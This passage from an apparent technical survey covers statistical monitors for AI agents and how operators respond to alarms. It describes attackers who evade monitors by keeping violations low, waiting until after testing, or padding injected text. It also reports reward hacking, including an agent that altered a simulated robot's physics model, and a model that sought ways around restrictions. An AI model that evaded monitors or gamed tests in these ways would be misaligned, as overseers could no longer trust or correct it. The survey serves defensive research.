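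If only one run in 1,000 is bad, a few failures in the calibration set matter little. The greater danger is an update that changes most runs at once. Suppose a new version of an agent misuses one of its tools, and its actions fail 20% of the time instead of 10%. The old monitor raises many alarms. If the operator assumes the new version just has a different style and recalibrates on its runs, the alarms stop because the monitor now treats a 20% failure rate as normal. The moving baseline that Helm and colleagues tested hid a gradual change in the same way.

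An operator can't tell from telemetry alone whether a new pattern is harmless. Before accepting a new baseline, the operator can run the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks and check the results independently. If the new version behaves differently but succeeds as often and breaks no rules, recalibration is reasonable.

This check needs to cover more than success at the task, as a recent case at OpenAI shows. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around it. A baseline learned from the new model's runs could have counted this behavior as normal, especially since persistence was part of what made the model useful. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents,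 and added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory. The first safeguards were deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

### Attackers who adapt to the alarm

Lorden's bound on detection delay assumes that behavior after the change follows one fixed distribution. An attacker who knows about the alarm can choose that distribution, and may prefer to cause harm slowly if this produces weaker evidence.

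In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculated how much harm can build up before a monitor stops the agent. The monitor counts tasks with a security violation. Its designer chooses a reference violation rate *p*₀ that a healthy agent should not exceed. The monitor is an e-process that averages many tests, each designed for a different rate above *p*₀. It permanently stops the agent when the average reaches 1/*α*, which limits the chance of stopping a healthy agent to *α*.

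However the attacker times the violations, the number above the reference rate in a deployment of *H* tasks can't exceed

√(½*H* [log(*H*/*α*) + (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀)]) + 1

for *H* of at least 8. With a reference rate of 10% and *α* of 5%, the limit is about 23 extra violations in 100 tasks and 270 in 10,000. The limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a deployment 100 times as long allows only about 12 times as much extra harm.

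A test designed for a single violation rate has no such limit because, like a CUSUM, it tends to miss rates well below its design rate. With a design rate of 60% and the same 5% false-alarm limit, an attacker who keeps the violation rate at 20% has at least a 73% chance of never triggering the alarm. Over 10,000 tasks, that attacker would cause about 1,000 extra violations.

Singh also tested both monitors against an automated attacker that knew the rule and could see the monitor's current value. Each simulated deployment had up to 24 tasks.

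| Monitor | Average violations per deployment |
|---|---|
| None | 12.00 |
| Test designed for one rate | 4.71 |
| Average of many tests | 3.81 |

Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 deployments without an attack. Part of the benefit came from ending deployments early. With the averaged test, the agent completed a mean of only 12.2 tasks, so the violation rate per completed task fell less sharply, from 50% to 31%.

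The guarantee is useful only if small amounts of harm are tolerable. An operator might accept 23 extra minor errors, but one leaked database could be a disaster. The monitor also needs a reliable record of violations. If the reference rate is set too high, an attacker can cause harm without producing any evidence against them.

An attacker can also wait until testing is over. In another of Singh's experiments, agents passed all 48 assessments while the attacker was inactive. Afterward, violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks when the attacker became active and in none of 191 when it stayed inactive. Testing an agent before release therefore can't replace monitoring it afterward. A monitor's calibration period has the same weakness, because an attacker can leave the agent alone until the baseline is set.

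Attackers can also sometimes change the quantities a detector measures. Several of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied partly on the length of tool results, which an attacker can influence. When the researchers lengthened the attacker's text, the tool-sequence network caught none of the attacks, down from 68%. The researchers did not test whether the longer attacks still worked on the agents.

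### When adding up weak evidence helps

*Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested whether a CUSUM could detect slow attacks, like those DART targets, in which the attacker spreads an instruction over several pieces of text. An existing detector scored each piece from 0 to 1 and raised an alarm at 0.50. The CUSUM added up how far the scores rose above the median for harmless text, about 0.43. Four consecutive pieces scoring 0.48 would add 0.20 to the sum without triggering the detector's alarm. Scores below the median, such as 0.42, would add nothing.

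The method worked only when the original detector gave the attacker's text slightly raised scores. In one group of coding tasks, the attacker's text usually raised the CUSUM more than harmless insertions did (AUROC 0.708). The highest single score did not separate the two (AUROC 0.417), so the improvement came from adding up evidence across steps. In a broader group of tasks, the detector scored almost every action at about 0.42, whether or not it was part of an attack. The CUSUM's AUROC fell to 0.167, and no other baseline level made it work. In Lorden's formula, the evidence per step was zero or negative, so waiting longer could not help.

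The positive result comes from only four attacked runs on three tasks, compared with six runs containing harmless insertions. It shows how accumulation can work but doesn't reliably estimate accuracy. Corll also tested nine attacks that were more obvious. On these, the CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.828 for the highest single score, a difference small enough to be chance. Accumulation adds little when one piece of text already reveals the attack.

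### Shifts that the trajectory doesn't reveal

Even a capable language model sometimes needs more than the record of an agent's actions to monitor the agent. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Human reviewers found reward hacking in 314 of the paper's 456 runs. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, usually after legitimate work, so many of these runs contain the kind of change a regime-shift monitor is meant to detect.

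The researchers gave a language model the task description, the trajectory and the final result for a sample of runs, and asked whether each contained reward hacking. Its accuracy was 36%. It missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of those without it. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the trajectories seem to have misled the model, possibly because some honest runs contain an abandoned attempt to cheat and a successful exploit can look like ordinary work.

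In one run, the agent had to write a program that generated movements for a simulated robot. Its most suspicious recorded actions were edits to that program and a scratch file. After the agent's last action, the grader ran the program, which changed the robot's physical model and made the task much easier. The trajectory included the code, but a monitor that recorded only the type and success of each action would not have detected the problem.

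BenchShield also records what happens outside the agent's trajectory, such as which files reach the grader and where the final score comes from. It combines these records with language models that examine selected evidence. In a test of 144 runs, it gave a verdict on 87.5%, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 36% result, because many of the runs were replays of known exploits or runs in which the agent received guidance to stay honest. Still, the large difference suggests that, for this kind of failure, recording more of the agent's surroundings would help more than applying a better changepoint method to the same trajectory.

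## How alarms could guide human and automated oversight

An alarm helps only if someone or something acts on it. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs a day, a detector flags 90 of the 100 bad runs and 4,995 healthy ones. If an operator stopped every flagged run, about 55 healthy runs would be lost for each bad run stopped. Only recording the alarms would avoid almost all of that loss but would prevent no harm.

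### Matching the response to the alarm

The table lists the main responses, roughly from the cheapest to the most disruptive. The last column is a judgment, not a measurement.

| Response | Cost if the agent was healthy | Precision it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and its evidence | Storage | Almost none |
| Check the agent more often | Extra monitoring | Under 1% |
| Ask a second model | One or more model calls | Under 1% |
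| Remind the agent of its task | Some tokens, and possibly a distracted agent | A few percent |
| Roll back and try again | Repeated work, and possibly a worse result | Depends on how often a retry spoils a good run |
| Pause for a person | Delay and staff time | Depends on how many alarms the staff can review |
| Stop the run | All unfinished work | High, unless the possible harm is severe |

If a response saves *B* when the alarm is real and costs *C* when it is false, responding is worthwhile on average when the alarm's precision is above *C* / (*B* + *C*). If responding to a real alarm saves $500, a pause that costs $5 is worthwhile above about 1% precision, and a stop that destroys $50 of work is worthwhile above about 9%. The detector in the example has a precision of 1.8%, which justifies the pause but not the stop. If stopping a bad run prevented $50,000 of damage, the stop would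 be worthwhile above about 0.1%.

This calculation doesn't account for how many reviewers are available. At ten minutes each, 5,085 reviews take about 848 hours, or a day's work for 106 people.

An operator can also respond to an alarm by restricting only certain actions. A suspect agent could continue to read files while the system holds its payments, emails and deletions for review. A false alarm then delays only a few actions, and a real one still prevents damage that can't be rolled back. Stopping the whole run can itself cause damage, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

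In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested graded responses on coding agents. Their monitor is a language model that reads the agent's recent steps and its proposed next action. If the agent is on track or has made only minor mistakes, the action goes ahead and the monitor adds advice. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the action and has the agent try again with guidance. The first check comes after five steps. Each check that leads only to advice lengthens the next interval by two steps, up to 20, and each discarded action resets it to five.

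The main test used 300 bug-fixing tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor.

| Responses available | When the monitor checks | Tasks solved | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 17.0% | 0 |
| Advice only | Adaptive interval | 35.0% | 6.8 |
| Discarding only | Adaptive interval | 38.0% | 5.7 |
| Both | Adaptive interval | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| Both | Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |
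| Both | Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Both | Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |

Having both responses worked better than having either alone. The adaptive monitor, which checked more often after trouble, solved as many tasks as one that checked every five steps, with about a quarter fewer checks.

Much of the gain over no monitor may come from GPT-5.2's skill at fixing bugs, because it gave advice even when the agent was doing well. When the agent was GPT-5-mini, the monitor raised the success rate only from 48.3% to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this smaller gain to shorter runs, which gave the monitor fewer chances to step in. The trigger was a language model's judgment, so the study is only indirect evidence for responses to a changepoint alarm or a switching model.

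A preliminary test gives some idea of how much unnecessary advice hurts an agent's performance. A simpler monitor advised the agent at fixed intervals on 145 tasks that the agent had already solved alone. The agent solved at least 88% of them again at every interval tested. Some of the failures were probably due to chance, because an agent rarely repeats all its successes. But reminders can do more damage in other settings. For example, DART's reminder made some data-stealing attacks more successful because it quoted the attacker.

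Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose two levels of response for financial firms. If an agent's written reasoning departs slightly from its usual pattern, a person reviews a sample while the agent keeps working. If the departure exceeds 1.5 times the alarm threshold, or a smaller departure continues past a review deadline, the system takes the agent offline, along with every agent that depends on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj intend the review, which takes little effort and is reversible, to handle most false alarms. Their simulation didn't test this because no agent reached the review stage. The ten healthy agents all stayed below the threshold, and the seven altered ones exceeded it by a factor of at least 3.3.

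### Asking a second model

An operator could pass all 5,085 alarms to the language-model judge that Dubey measured, which detected 54.8% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. If the judge's errors are independent of the detector's, about 49 real alarms and 260 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 1.8% to 16%, and human review would take about 52 hours instead of 848. But the two stages together would catch only 49 of the 100 bad runs, compared with 90 for the detector alone.

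These numbers are rough even if the errors are independent. Across the judge's 95% confidence intervals, the precision could be anywhere from 6% to 37%.

The errors may not be independent. Dubey's judge detected every change of goal but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context. It would keep all 90 real alarms if they all came from changes of goal, but only about 16 if they all came from corrupted context.

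The healthy runs that reach the judge are also unusual, because each has already set off the detector. A legitimate job with a lot of repetition might trigger both. If the judge flagged 20% of such runs, 999 false alarms would remain. But the judge might recognize from the text that the job requires repetition, and if it flagged only 1%, 50 would remain. An operator should measure a judge's accuracy on runs that the detector has flagged, not on a random sample.

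The operator also needs to know how many real alarms the judge dismisses. If errors are independent, the judge dismisses about 4,776 alarms, of which 41 are real. A random check of 100 dismissed alarms would find about one real case, so estimating the number of misses would take many hundreds of checks. If the judge instead ranked alarms for human review, none would be discarded, but staff might never reach the end of the list.

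### Rolling back and trying again

Dubey tested automatic repair on 120 runs in which an agent had to report a total. The two simple checks described earlier, on the total and on the required tool calls, flagged 55 runs with wrong answers. The system returned each of these runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let the agent continue from there. Because a second attempt can succeed by luck, Dubey compared this with a rollback that gave the agent no new information.

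| What the agent received after the rollback | Wrong runs recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% |
| The name of the check that had failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The specific error, with figures | 36% |
| An instruction to use its calculator | 28% |

Only the advantage of naming the failed check remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Of the 55 messages with figures, 26 contained the correct total, but those messages did no better, so the agent's success wasn't due to the message giving away the answer.

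Naming the failed check raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. It spoiled no correct answers, because the programs had flagged none. A statistical alarm also flags healthy runs, so acting on it can spoil some of them. If the operator in the running example rolled back all 5,085 flagged runs and recovered 45% of the bad ones, that would save about 40 runs. If the rollbacks also spoiled 1% of the healthy runs, they would ruin 50. If the judge filtered the flagged runs first, the same rates would save 22 runs and ruin about three.

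Dubey also tested repairs after behavior-based alarms, in 25 live runs with five types of planted failure. The monitor raised an alarm in 21 runs, and the system attempted a repair each time. A retry fixed four of the five goal changes but none of the other failures. With a broken tool, for example, the agent gets the same bad result when it retries. The alarms were still useful for loops, because the system ended all five looping runs at step 10 instead of step 30. These results suggest that the type of failure should determine the response, which favors alarms that identify the new mode.

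### Disagreement about when to interrupt

A designer might want to train an alarm to go off when a person would interrupt the agent, but people can disagree about when to do that. Modgil's three annotators barely agreed on which of 56 actions called for intervention. They could recommend that the agent pause, reconsider its approach or explain what was unclear. One annotator first flagged 53 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so it may not have needed an interruption.

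The annotator who flagged six actions had three in common with the one who flagged eight, and none in common with the one who flagged 15. A detector that copied the first annotator perfectly would have an F1 score of 0.43 on the second annotator's labels and zero on the third's. Scores against one person's labels may therefore be poor evidence of a detector's quality, since even a high score may only mean that it has learned that person's habits.

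Language models don't provide a stable standard either. Modgil had a Claude model judge the same run twice with identical settings. The model flagged 6 actions as points to reconsider the first time and 13 the second, and its F1 score fell from 0.545 to 0.222.

Modgil recommends collecting labels from many people and treating their answers as a distribution. A detector could then learn that, say, three people in ten would interrupt at a certain step. But even a perfect forecast of opinion wouldn't show that interrupting helps. Where possible, designers should score alarms against a planted onset or the first irreversible action, and use the copied runs described earlier to test the effect of interrupting.

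People can agree on narrower questions. Two experts reviewed 246 tasks that agents had solved with Cadence and judged whether each run contained a mistake that would probably have caused failure without the monitor's correction. Their agreement was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. They knew how each run had ended and could see what the monitor had done, so their task was much easier than deciding when to step in. Their labels can show whether an intervention mattered, but not whether it came at the best time.

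### Alert fatigue and what to show a reviewer

People who see many false alarms tend to stop taking them seriously, a problem known as alert fatigue. At a precision of 1.8%, a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 98% of the time. After the judge filters the alarms, about one in six is real, so reading them is more clearly worthwhile. An edge trigger, or a rule that combines all alarms from one run into a single case, prevents an agent that stays in one bad mode from filling the queue with repeated alarms.

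Adding a human supervisor doesn't guarantee oversight. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn that opaque agents that delegate tasks to each other increase the supervisor's workload and leave less time to intervene. They don't assess how well people can supervise such systems, because that would require experiments with people.

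The alarm's content probably matters too. A CUSUM value of 7.17 means little to someone who hasn't studied the detector. A more useful message for the utils.py run might be: "The agent has probably been looping since step 12. The same edit to utils.py has failed four times, and no other file has changed." (The step number is invented.) The reviewer can check each statement in the record and see at once if the repetition is legitimate. Unlike a score, the message also suggests what to do next.

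A confident label may mislead reviewers. Someone who reads "hijacked" may look for signs of an attack and overlook an ordinary error. A switching model can also assign only the modes it already includes, so the message should give the label's probability and indicate when no mode fits well.

The studies by Dubey, Modgil, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether labels help human reviewers more than scores. In Dubey's repair experiment, naming the failed check helped an agent correct itself, but people may respond differently. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to see the same alarms with either a score or a label and evidence. It should measure the reviewers' speed and accuracy, and include false alarms with plausible but wrong labels.

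### Monitoring in practice and in law

A response can also go beyond the run that raised the alarm. In the case described earlier, OpenAI responded to misbehavior in individual runs by pausing access to the model and changing the whole deployment.

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can detect anomalies, stay aware of *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output), override the output and stop the system "in a safe state". An alarm for regime shifts could help people detect anomalies, but the article doesn't require any particular method or level of accuracy.

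These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legislation, the Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

Organizations that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months and report risks or incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The full wording of *Article 26* also requires them to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. One unchecked alarm from a detector with a precision of 1.8% would be a weak reason to suspend a system, but a confirmed alarm could be enough.

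A threshold alone would be poor evidence of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that organizations need a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Making reviewers aware of automation bias is not enough either. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects system design and context of use as causes of the bias. Awareness also won't reduce the workload of a reviewer who receives thousands of alarms a day.

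An alarm alone is not a reportable incident. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. A false alarm doesn't meet this definition, nor does a correct alarm that stops an agent before any such harm occurs. The article's date on the site is 2 August 2026, 16 months before the Commission's date for the first high-risk rules.

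*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that Article 73 covers only providers of high-risk systems. A separate rule requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. According to the Commission's timeline, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

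If harm occurs, investigators can apply smoothing to the complete run to estimate when the agent's behavior changed. The alarm records also show when the alarm went off and who responded, so investigators can tell a late alarm from one that staff ignored.
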